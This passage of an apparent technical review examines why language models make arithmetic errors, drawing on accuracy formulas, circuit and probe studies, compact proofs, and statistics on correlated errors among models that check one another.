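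GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also use three-digit tokens, and their misalignment errors rose and fell in the same three-digit cycle. When they misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places. The Gemini and Gemma models have one token per digit and usually shifted by one place, so the typical shift in both groups was one token. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so long tokens are not the whole problem.

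### A formula for accuracy

Raju and Netrapalli, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, tested their accuracy formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which write out working before they answer. They used about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- adding two decimal numbers
- adding them by a prescribed method
- adding two binary numbers
- multiplying a number by 7869
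- applying a chain of steps such as "multiply by 3 and add 2"
- choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours
- listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle

Their formula comes from the following argument:

1. Imagine an ideal transformer that always performs the task correctly. The real model's final vector differs from the ideal one by an error vector.
2. The model writes a wrong token when the error vector is longer than some threshold. The whole answer is right if even the largest error made while writing it stays below the threshold.
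3. The largest error has *q* components, one for each direction that leads to a plausible wrong token. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0.
4. The model should attend to only a few tokens at each step, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. If their effects all push the same way, the error grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*, and its variance in proportion to *c*².
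5. The accuracy is the probability that the squares of the *q* components add up to less than the square of the threshold.

The result is

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where γ(*s*, *x*) is the integral of *t*<sup>*s*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*t*</sup> from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral continued to infinity. The parameter *r* measures the noise relative to the threshold. When *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>.

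The average squared error reaches the squared threshold when *c* = 1/√*r*. At that length, accuracy is somewhere between 55% and 75%, depending on *q*. The table gives this length for five of the tasks, calculated from Raju and Netrapalli's fitted values of *r*:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 61 items | 66 | 141 |
| Add two numbers | 16 digits | 16 | Formula fails |
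| Add by a prescribed method | 24 digits | 32 | 21 |
| Add two binary numbers | 11 digits | 15 | 14 |
| Multiply by 7869 | 7 digits | 8 | 11 |

For very long tasks, accuracy falls as a power of *c*. Because *x* is proportional to 1/*c*², it is small for these tasks, and γ(*s*, *x*) is close to *x*<sup>*s*</sup>/*s*. Since *s* is *q*/2, accuracy is proportional to *c*<sup>−*q*</sup>. In a more general version, where the variance grows as *c*<sup>2α</sup>, accuracy is proportional to *c*<sup>−α*q*</sup>. The paper's main text mistakenly gives *c*<sup>−2α*q*</sup>, but the expansion in its appendix has the right exponent. With α = 1 and *q* = 2, doubling the length of a very long task divides accuracy by 4, rather than the 16 implied by the main text's exponent.

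The formula fits most of the measured curves well, but this is weaker evidence for the mechanism behind it. Setting α to ½, which would mean that the small errors are unrelated and partly cancel, fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli preferred α = 1 because it gave values of *q* that they could interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. However, one of those values, for Gemini 2.5 Pro using the prescribed method of addition, is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of tokens.

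### Where the formula fails, and a prompt that helps

On ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied erratically with length and did not follow the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair, handle the carries and put the number back together. With this prompt, the model's accuracy followed the formula. This supports their explanation, although they did not check which methods the model had used before. A smooth function of length also can't reproduce GPT-5's three-digit cycle.

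Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately with another prompt, which told it to turn each number into a polynomial (34 becomes 3*x* + 4), multiply the polynomials, and convert the result back into a number. The length 1/√*r* rose from 7 digits to 16, making Flash more accurate than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the ordinary prompt.

Raju and Netrapalli attribute the improvement to labelling each digit with its place, which they say helps the model attend to the right one. But the polynomial prompt also divided the work into much smaller steps, while the ordinary prompt asked for the product of a whole number and a single digit in one step. The smaller steps could account for some or all of the improvement.

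### Independent errors or accumulating noise

The two papers imply quite different declines in accuracy. A third possibility, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes, is that the chance of an error rises with each step as the model loses track of its own earlier work. The table compares the three using made-up but plausible parameters:

| Digits | Independent errors | Accumulating noise | Rising error rate |
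|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 50 | 91% | 98% | 88% |
| 100 | 83% | 63% | 60% |
| 200 | 68% | 22% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The first column of results assumes a 1% chance of error at each close carry, the second uses *q* = 2 and *r* = 0.0001, and the third assumes a 0.01% chance of error at the first digit, 0.02% at the second and so on. Independent errors lower accuracy somewhat even on short sums, while accumulating noise has almost no effect up to a certain length and a large effect beyond it.

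Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula with independent errors for each output token fits their data badly, whereas *AI-rithmetic* finds that close carry errors look largely independent. These findings may be compatible, because *AI-rithmetic* tested independence only on sums with 15 close carries and did not show that *p* is the same for short and long sums. If *p* rises with length, errors could be independent within every sum even though overall accuracy stays high at first and then drops as sums get longer. To match the accumulating-noise figures in the table, *p* would have to be about 0.2% at 50 digits and 2.4% at 100.

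The papers also measured different things. The independence test included only correct answers and close carry errors, while Raju and Netrapalli counted every wrong answer, including any misalignments. One prompt asked for the answer alone, while the other experiments let models produce long working, which adds irrelevant tokens that can draw attention. Some of the eight tasks, such as reversing a list, involve no carries. Even within arithmetic, errors may follow different laws in different tasks. Bolton and colleagues found that small models' multiplication errors did not fit a noise model developed for addition.

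Fitting more accuracy curves probably won't show whether errors are independent or become more frequent as a calculation goes on. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges that its parameters come from such a curve, not from direct measurements of the error rate at each step. Recording where the first error falls in answers of several lengths would be more useful. If errors are independent, the chance of failing at the next close carry should be the same throughout the answer, whereas a rising error rate would put more of the first errors late in the answer.

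### Whether transformers can combine steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. They argued that such failures occur because transformers match parts of a problem to calculations they have seen in training, rather than learning to combine steps into a general procedure.

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) reports mainly on GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included full working. The calculations it got right contained parts that were more common in the training data than those in the calculations it got wrong. This is only a correlation, since easy calculations might also be common ones. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a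 size not in its training data, the written working contained at least one mistake in 82.3% of the correct answers, so it can't have reached those answers just by following its working.

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that if errors at each step are independent, accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% error rate per step, accuracy is about 37% after 100 steps, ignoring the rare cases where mistakes cancel out. The same applies to a person who knows long multiplication perfectly but sometimes slips, so the argument shows that a fixed error rate makes long calculations unreliable, not that transformers can't combine steps.

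Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative explanation. They reused a task from *Faith and Fate*, choosing numbers that are not neighbours, and put a complete algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still fell with length, and the decline matched the formula. Because the prompt supplied the method, not knowing it can't explain the decline, and noise is a reasonable alternative. However, Raju and Netrapalli tested newer models that could write long working, so their results don't show that noise caused GPT-3's failures. Those failures look much more like the failures of the small addition models that could not handle numbers longer than their training examples.

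### Models released in 2026

Newer models have gone well past the limits these papers measured. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 220 problems, with 20 sums or products at each length. The comparison is dated 31 October 2026. The larger models ran with higher reasoning settings and could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem. Mohsenvand lists no calculator or code tools among their settings.

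| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60/60 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60/60 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59/60 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38/60 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 82/120 |

A perfect score on 60 sums makes an error rate above about 5% unlikely, though the model may still fail on some sums. The multiplication results are a bigger advance than the addition results. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, also from 2026, measures a question's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. Accuracy in its tests was often close to zero for scores above 100, which is the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Two 20-digit numbers without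 zeros score 1,600, and four of the models in the table got every product of that length right.

In many of the remaining failures, the model ran out of tokens rather than miscalculating. This happened in 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures and 93 of Qwen3.5-27B's 99. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the limit. Their seven wrong answers looked just like right ones and differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

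These results also allow a rough check of the error laws. Together, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got 37 of 40 sums right at 300 digits. From that rate, independent errors would leave about 31 of 40 sums right at 1,000 digits, while the accumulating-noise formula with *q* = 2 predicts about 8. The models got 36. Forty sums are too few to establish a law, but accuracy clearly fell far less than that version of the formula predicts, possibly because these models split a long sum into short blocks, so that no single step depends on the full length.

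An informal check called *LLM Mental Math* found a similar improvement in multiplication. In its update of 15 June 2026, which asked each of seven questions five times, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. The questions are always the same, and a model might have seen the answer to the hardest one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, in training.

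Much of the improvement probably comes from models writing out their working. In the August survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested Gemini 3 on a wide range of number tasks, including fractions and scientific notation. On longer inputs, accuracy rose from 63.4% with minimal thinking to 85.0% with extensive thinking, which used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter inputs, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.

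### What tools fix

A model can avoid carrying errors by using a calculator or running a short program. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate on long sums when it could run code, because it usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the addition. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

Newer models don't always use tools when they should. *To Call or Not to Call* (May 2026) gave models a calculator for word problems with large numbers. The calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model, but GPT-5.5 left it unused on many questions where it would have helped. Some smaller models, versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, instead called the calculator on almost every question where it didn't help, and sometimes got questions wrong with it that they had got right without it.

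Tools also can't correct a badly chosen calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (November 2026) reported tests of three Qwen3 models on problems that varied the length of the numbers and the number of operations separately. Having the model write the calculation in Lean, a language that a computer can check and run, raised average accuracy and made long numbers less of a problem. Extra operations remained difficult because the model still had to work out which numbers to combine and how.

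Mohsenvand's system does arithmetic with a neural network but doesn't give it a long context. An ordinary program lays out the problem in a grid and gives a small model three cells at a time. The model outputs the digit, the carry and the next operation, without access to its earlier steps. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, and the model gets all of them right. Mohsenvand proved that this makes every step correct on numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program works correctly. The system solved all 220 problems, while its underlying model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had solved only 23 by itself.

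The guarantee covers only the grid. A conversational version of the model must itself turn a word problem into a calculation, and it did this correctly for 92.8% of the problems in one test.

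## Whether circuit explanations account for a model's errors

Researchers often look for a circuit using only questions the model answers correctly, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they traced the heuristics circuit in Llama3-8B. A circuit selected and scored on those questions alone can score highly whatever it does on the questions the model gets wrong.

Including every question in a test barely helps show whether a circuit explanation accounts for a model's errors if those errors are rare. A pocket calculator would agree with the retrained one-layer addition model on almost 99% of questions without reproducing any of its mistakes. The test of whether the mapped components of the later addition models are enough by themselves has the same weakness.

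### Two scores instead of one

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scores a circuit separately on the model's right and wrong answers. For each question, the full model and the circuit both choose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed list of candidates. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly. If the model answers 0901 for 555 + 446, the circuit must also answer 0901 to count towards error agreement. The correct answer, 1001, does not count, and neither does a different wrong answer such as 0001.

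Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. A circuit gives the same answer as the model on 940 of those 950 questions (98.9%), but on only 10 of the 50 that the model gets wrong (20%). The circuit still agrees with the model on 95% of all questions.

The main test was a language task called indirect object identification, in which the model must identify who receives something. The correct continuation of "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" is "Sara". The two names are the only candidates, so the only possible error is to repeat the giver's name. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, made this error on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

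Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand and circuits from three automatic methods. These are the results when they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (26 attention heads) | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
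| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Faithfulness here is based on the right name's average lead over the wrong one. By this measure, the circuit found by hand looks almost perfect. A score above 1 means this lead is larger in the circuit than in the full model.

All four circuits reproduce fewer than half of the model's errors, which is worse than choosing a name at random. They mostly give the right answer on the prompts where the model fails, which suggests that they leave out whatever causes the errors. The automatic methods selected connections that kept the circuit's output probabilities close to the full model's, whether the model was right or wrong, so they were not optimising for right answers.

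### When the gap shrinks

The model's errors might be cases where its top two choices are so close that a small difference between circuit and model is enough to change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer for which the model's first choice had a similar lead over its second. On these matched prompts, the hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and only 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap between the two rates fell from 57 percentage points to 40.

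Close calls explained more of the gap between right answers and errors on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B, which kept 2% of the model's connections, reproduced 80.0% of all the model's right answers to the harder ARC questions and 54.9% of its errors. On the matched right answers, the figure fell to 46.7%. In several other ARC tests, a gap remained after matching.

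Another possibility is that the automatic methods were given too few errors. Of the 13,000 prompts used to find circuits for the name task, GPT-2 got only 135 wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight in ACDC, average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appeared for Gemma-2 2B on the harder ARC questions, where 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

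The gap between how often a circuit reproduces right answers and how often it reproduces errors disappeared in one task, where a four-layer model had to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The model chose from 14 names and was wrong about 35% of the time. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. But the gap can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer right answers. For a hand-found circuit on this task, replacing the parts of the model outside the circuit with values from other prompts instead of averages cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

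### Subtraction

The only arithmetic task in the main comparison was subtraction by Llama-3.1 8B, with answers from 0 to 99. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the model made only seven errors on the test questions. With a hundred possible answers, a circuit is unlikely to match the model's wrong answer by chance, so a reproduced error is stronger evidence that the circuit accounts for the model's error than it is in the name task.

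The subtraction circuits have a standard faithfulness score of 0.995, averaged over circuits of different sizes, where 1 would match the full model. About 80% of the weight in this average comes from circuits that keep at least a fifth of the model's connections, so it is weak evidence about small circuits. The score also measures support for the right answer, not whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model.

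There is little evidence about those mistakes, because Llama got only 56 of 1,000 test questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the agreement rates only as curves across circuit sizes, and with so few errors, a measured error agreement of 50% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Only 20 of the 56 errors could be paired with a right answer that had a similar lead. The name task therefore provides much stronger evidence of missing errors than subtraction does.

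### Putting the errors back

If the circuit found by hand lacks the parts that cause GPT-2's errors, adding them should make the circuit reproduce those errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one position in the prompt, and selected 63. They then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong.

The new circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. It reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 correct answers. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The improvement was smaller but still present when Zhang and colleagues filled in the parts missing from the circuit with values from other prompts. The new circuit is much larger, with 89 head positions instead of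 26.

In the original circuit, some heads copy a name into the answer, and others steer them away from the name that appears twice. Several of the restored heads carry information about the object, such as "bone", which alters this steering and makes the copying heads pick the wrong name. Inserting only the altered steering signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information with what the model computes for "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of them.

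The other cause is in the first layer, where five restored heads change how the model represents the right name, making it harder for the copying heads to retrieve. This change alone reproduced 35 of the errors. Studying prompts that the model gets right would not have revealed either cause.

### Why matching errors is not enough

Zhang and colleagues call exact error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. A circuit can arrive at the model's wrong answer for a different reason, especially when there are only two candidates. In one experiment, they raised error agreement by filling in the missing parts of a circuit with values from prompts that the model got wrong. But adding a fixed bonus to the repeated name's score reproduced at least as many errors, and such a bonus doesn't explain how the model works. The 63 additions passed this check, since a bonus that lost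 as many right answers reached only 20.4% error agreement.

A circuit needs to be tested against a model's errors only if it is meant to explain them. Failing to account for errors would not refute a circuit meant only to explain how the model succeeds, but such a circuit can't be used to diagnose failures. An explanation of partial generalisation has to cover both successes and failures.

### Reading errors from internal states

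Researchers can use probes to predict a model's errors without identifying a circuit. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used them to predict when Gemma 2 2B would get a three-digit sum wrong. They looked at the model's internal state just before it wrote the hundreds digit, which was wrong in all but one of the model's 3,329 errors.

Researchers trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write, and another to read the correct digit. Half of their examples were sums the model got wrong, yet both probes were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. Detectors based on such probes told right answers from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy, and the best came close to 95%.

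The probe for the correct digit might have learned to add the numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5. These probes could read the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not predict the answer well, so having the input digits was not enough for a probe to work out the sum. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the model does not fully use.

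Another possible explanation, which Sun and colleagues' experiments don't rule out, is that their error detector recognises questions whose tens digits sum to 9. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B is least reliable on the hundreds digit in these questions. If all the errors fell on them, a detector that only checked for a column sum of 9 would catch every error and wrongly flag about 10% of the right answers, making it 95% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe for the correct digit could use the same shortcut, because the model would have got the carry wrong in nearly every question in that sample with a column sum of 9. Sun and colleagues balanced their examples by answer digit and correctness, but not by column sum. Comparing right and wrong answers to questions with the same column sums would show whether the detector and probe depend on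 this shortcut.

The detectors' 95% accuracy would also be less useful in practice than it sounds, because Gemma normally gets only 1.04% of these sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that was right 95% of the time would catch 99 of the 104 errors, but it would also flag about 495 right answers, so five out of six warnings would be false.

Detectors trained on plain sums worked almost as well on the steps of word problems, with about 85% accuracy when the model wrote each step as an equation. On free-form working, the best detector reached 72%. To test whether the warnings could help correct errors, Sun and colleagues flagged 178 wrong steps to the model as suspicious. It corrected 21 of them (11.8%), so pointing out an error evidently does not give the model a better way to do the sum.

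### Models that can add but don't check

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked why language models overlook simple errors in worked solutions. They had four small models judge whether solutions to short word problems were valid. A solution might say "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", where the two results disagree. The models noticed many errors of this kind, though Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 60% of the test pairs correctly.

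The circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found for this task depend on "consistency heads", attention heads that compare the two results. If the models rely on these heads, they should miss an error that appears in both results, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The models did have great difficulty with such solutions, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected only 12.4% of the errors. Replacing the output of just six consistency heads with their output on a detectable error changed its judgement in many cases.

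All four models could do the sums with 100% accuracy. They seem to make errors because they compare the numbers in their middle layers, while a probe could read the correct sum only in later ones. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied Qwen's state from layer 22 back into layer 1, its accuracy on the repeated errors improved by about 81%. This shows that the model can use the sum if it is available early enough, though in this experiment the researchers supplied it.

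Bertolazzi and colleagues found their circuits using only prompts that the models had judged correctly, a practice that can hide errors. The circuit still led to an explanation of a failure, because they worked out which cases it would get wrong and then tested the model on those cases. Quirke and Barez did the same with long carries.

### What an untrained network already contains

Probes for arithmetic have a further problem, which Gomezjurado Gonzalez demonstrated with models that compute one Collatz step in base 8. She trained the same kind of probe on three things: the encoder of a trained model, an encoder with random weights that had never been trained, and the raw input digits. The table shows how accurately the probes could read four quantities:

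| Quantity | Raw digits | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry into the second digit from the right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total carry depth | 86.3% | 90.4% | 99.2% |
| Leading digit of the answer | 60.7% | 85.2% | 99.5% |

In base 8, the last two digits of a number determine its remainder after division by 16, so any representation that preserves the digits also contains the remainder. A perfect score on the remainder therefore gives no information about what the model has learned, and the same is true of a perfect score on the first carry. Only quantities that combine several digits distinguish the trained encoder from the untrained one, and the untrained encoder does surprisingly well even on those.

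The usual check, training the probe on random labels, does not catch this problem. Probes trained this way scored no better than chance on all three inputs, which shows only that the original probe is not simply memorising labels. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the input itself. A randomly initialised Pythia-160M, a small language model, gave similar results, with perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 4 and 8.

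This finding does not overturn the results of Sun and colleagues, whose probes decoded the answer much more accurately from late layers than from early ones. But the leading digit of a sum is the kind of quantity on which an untrained encoder reached 85%, so their scores of over 90% would be easier to interpret alongside scores from an untrained Gemma.

### Proving how often a model is right

Ablations and probes test a model on samples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used a circuit to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

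"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to most. Testing all 16.8 million inputs would give the exact accuracy, but exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible for larger tasks. A compact proof uses the explanation of how the model works to check far fewer cases, and assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

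For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. It is then enough to check the simpler ones. They applied their methods to 151 models:

| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.31% | About 34 million |
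| Use the explanation more fully | 70.2% | About 2 million |

Proofs that take less compute guarantee much lower accuracy than the models achieve. The 95.31% guarantee leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although an average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. One of the proofs that takes the least compute guarantees less than 0.001% accuracy. The main obstacle is that small unexplained differences could, in the worst case, all add up in the same direction. This doesn't happen in practice, but the proof has to allow for it unless there is an explanation of why it doesn't.

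*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, because a better explanation should give a higher guarantee or a shorter proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs this way in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. For about half the networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing, although all 100 networks were perfectly accurate. When the researchers examined these failures, they found that many of the networks worked differently from how the explanation described.

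Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Other researchers had supported that explanation by changing the networks' internal values and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. Such experiments can therefore seem to confirm a wrong explanation. However, a failed proof does not show that an explanation is wrong, because the method of proof may be too conservative.

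For modular addition, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, proved a more limited result about the MLP layer. They showed that its neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This let them prove that the relative error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The measured error was only 3% to 5%. The guarantee covers one part of the calculation and does not establish how often the network's final answer is right.

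An accuracy guarantee limits how many errors a model can make but does not explain any of them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead certify, for small image-recognition networks, that a circuit's output scores stay within a fixed tolerance of the full model's for every input in a region around chosen examples. If the model scores a wrong answer above all others by more than twice that tolerance, the circuit must give the same wrong answer. The guarantee applies only inside those regions, so it covers an error only if a chosen example is near it.

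## What uneven competence means for relying on deployed systems

Nobody has a proof of accuracy for a large deployed system, so people decide how far to rely on one from its test results and from how well it has done for them so far. Partial generalisation is a reason to doubt both. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that has learned a real procedure can answer questions it has never seen, so people reasonably come to trust it.
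2. Tests mostly sample the common kinds of question.
3. If the procedure doesn't cover some rare kind of question, the system fails on most or all questions of that kind, rather than on a few at random.
4. People may ask that kind of question far more often than the testers did.

The three-column rule for addition gets 98.65% of random five-digit sums right, but it can fail on nearly all the sums a particular user needs. Suppose an accountant uses a system that follows this rule to check that two amounts add up to exactly 100,000, such as 45,678 and 54,322. The units add up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry has to pass through four 9s. Unless both amounts are whole thousands, every pair of five-digit numbers with this total needs a carry through at least two 9s, and the rule gets it wrong. The system would therefore fail on about 99.9% of these pairs. The example is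 invented, but checking that two amounts make a round total is an ordinary task.

People also take success on hard tasks as a reason to trust performance on easy ones. This usually works with other people because, as *AI-rithmetic* points out, arithmetic is part of the foundation of advanced mathematics. It worked badly with language models in 2025, when some won medals in international mathematics competitions but models of the same generation still got long sums wrong.

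### What a million random tests can miss

A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing all of *n* random tests. Setting that chance equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For a million tests, that bound is three in a million.

The bound holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. It is also an average over all of them, so a class that makes up one question in a million could fail every time without breaking it. Long carry cascades are often much rarer than that. In a 15-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least *k* 9s can start in any of 15 − *k* columns, so a million random sums should contain about 10<sup>6</sup> × (15 − *k*) × 0.45 × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> of them:

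| 9s the carry passes through | Expected number in a million random 15-digit sums |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 58,500 |
| 4 or more | 495 |
| 6 or more | 4 |
| 8 or more | 0.03 |
| 10 or more | 0.0002 |

Testing a million random sums is therefore very unlikely to reveal a failure on carries through ten columns that each sum to 9. It would take about 13 billion random sums to have a 95% chance of including one such case. But a tester who knows that columns summing to 9 are difficult can write a short program to generate a thousand of these sums. If the system gets them all right, its failure rate on that class is probably below 0.3%.

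Even a system with a low bound on its failure rate can fail often if it is heavily used. A system that fails on three in a million questions and answers 100 million a day would fail 300 times a day, assuming its users ask the same mix of questions as the testers did.

### Why a second model may not catch the error

Having a second system check the answer helps less when both systems fail on the same cases. If two systems each got 1.35% of sums wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.018% of sums. Two copies of the three-column rule are both wrong on the same 1.35%, and they give the same wrong answers. Separately trained networks can also share failures, as the Collatz models did even though their inputs were written in different bases.

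Large language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. A figure above 33% is not surprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Checking one company's best model against another's may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

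Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model to mark another's answers. The marking model accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

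Adding more models catches fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

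Kohli summarises this with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is 2.18. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could take the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators themselves disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the correlation remained when he compared items of similar difficulty, and he found about two effective votes in a different task as well.

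*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.1%, so pairwise failure rates would have led someone to underestimate how often all the models fail together. Voting among the models can't solve those 17 problems, because none of them gave the right answer. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a joint failure.

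A common piece of advice is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. Suppose two models wrongly accept a share *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

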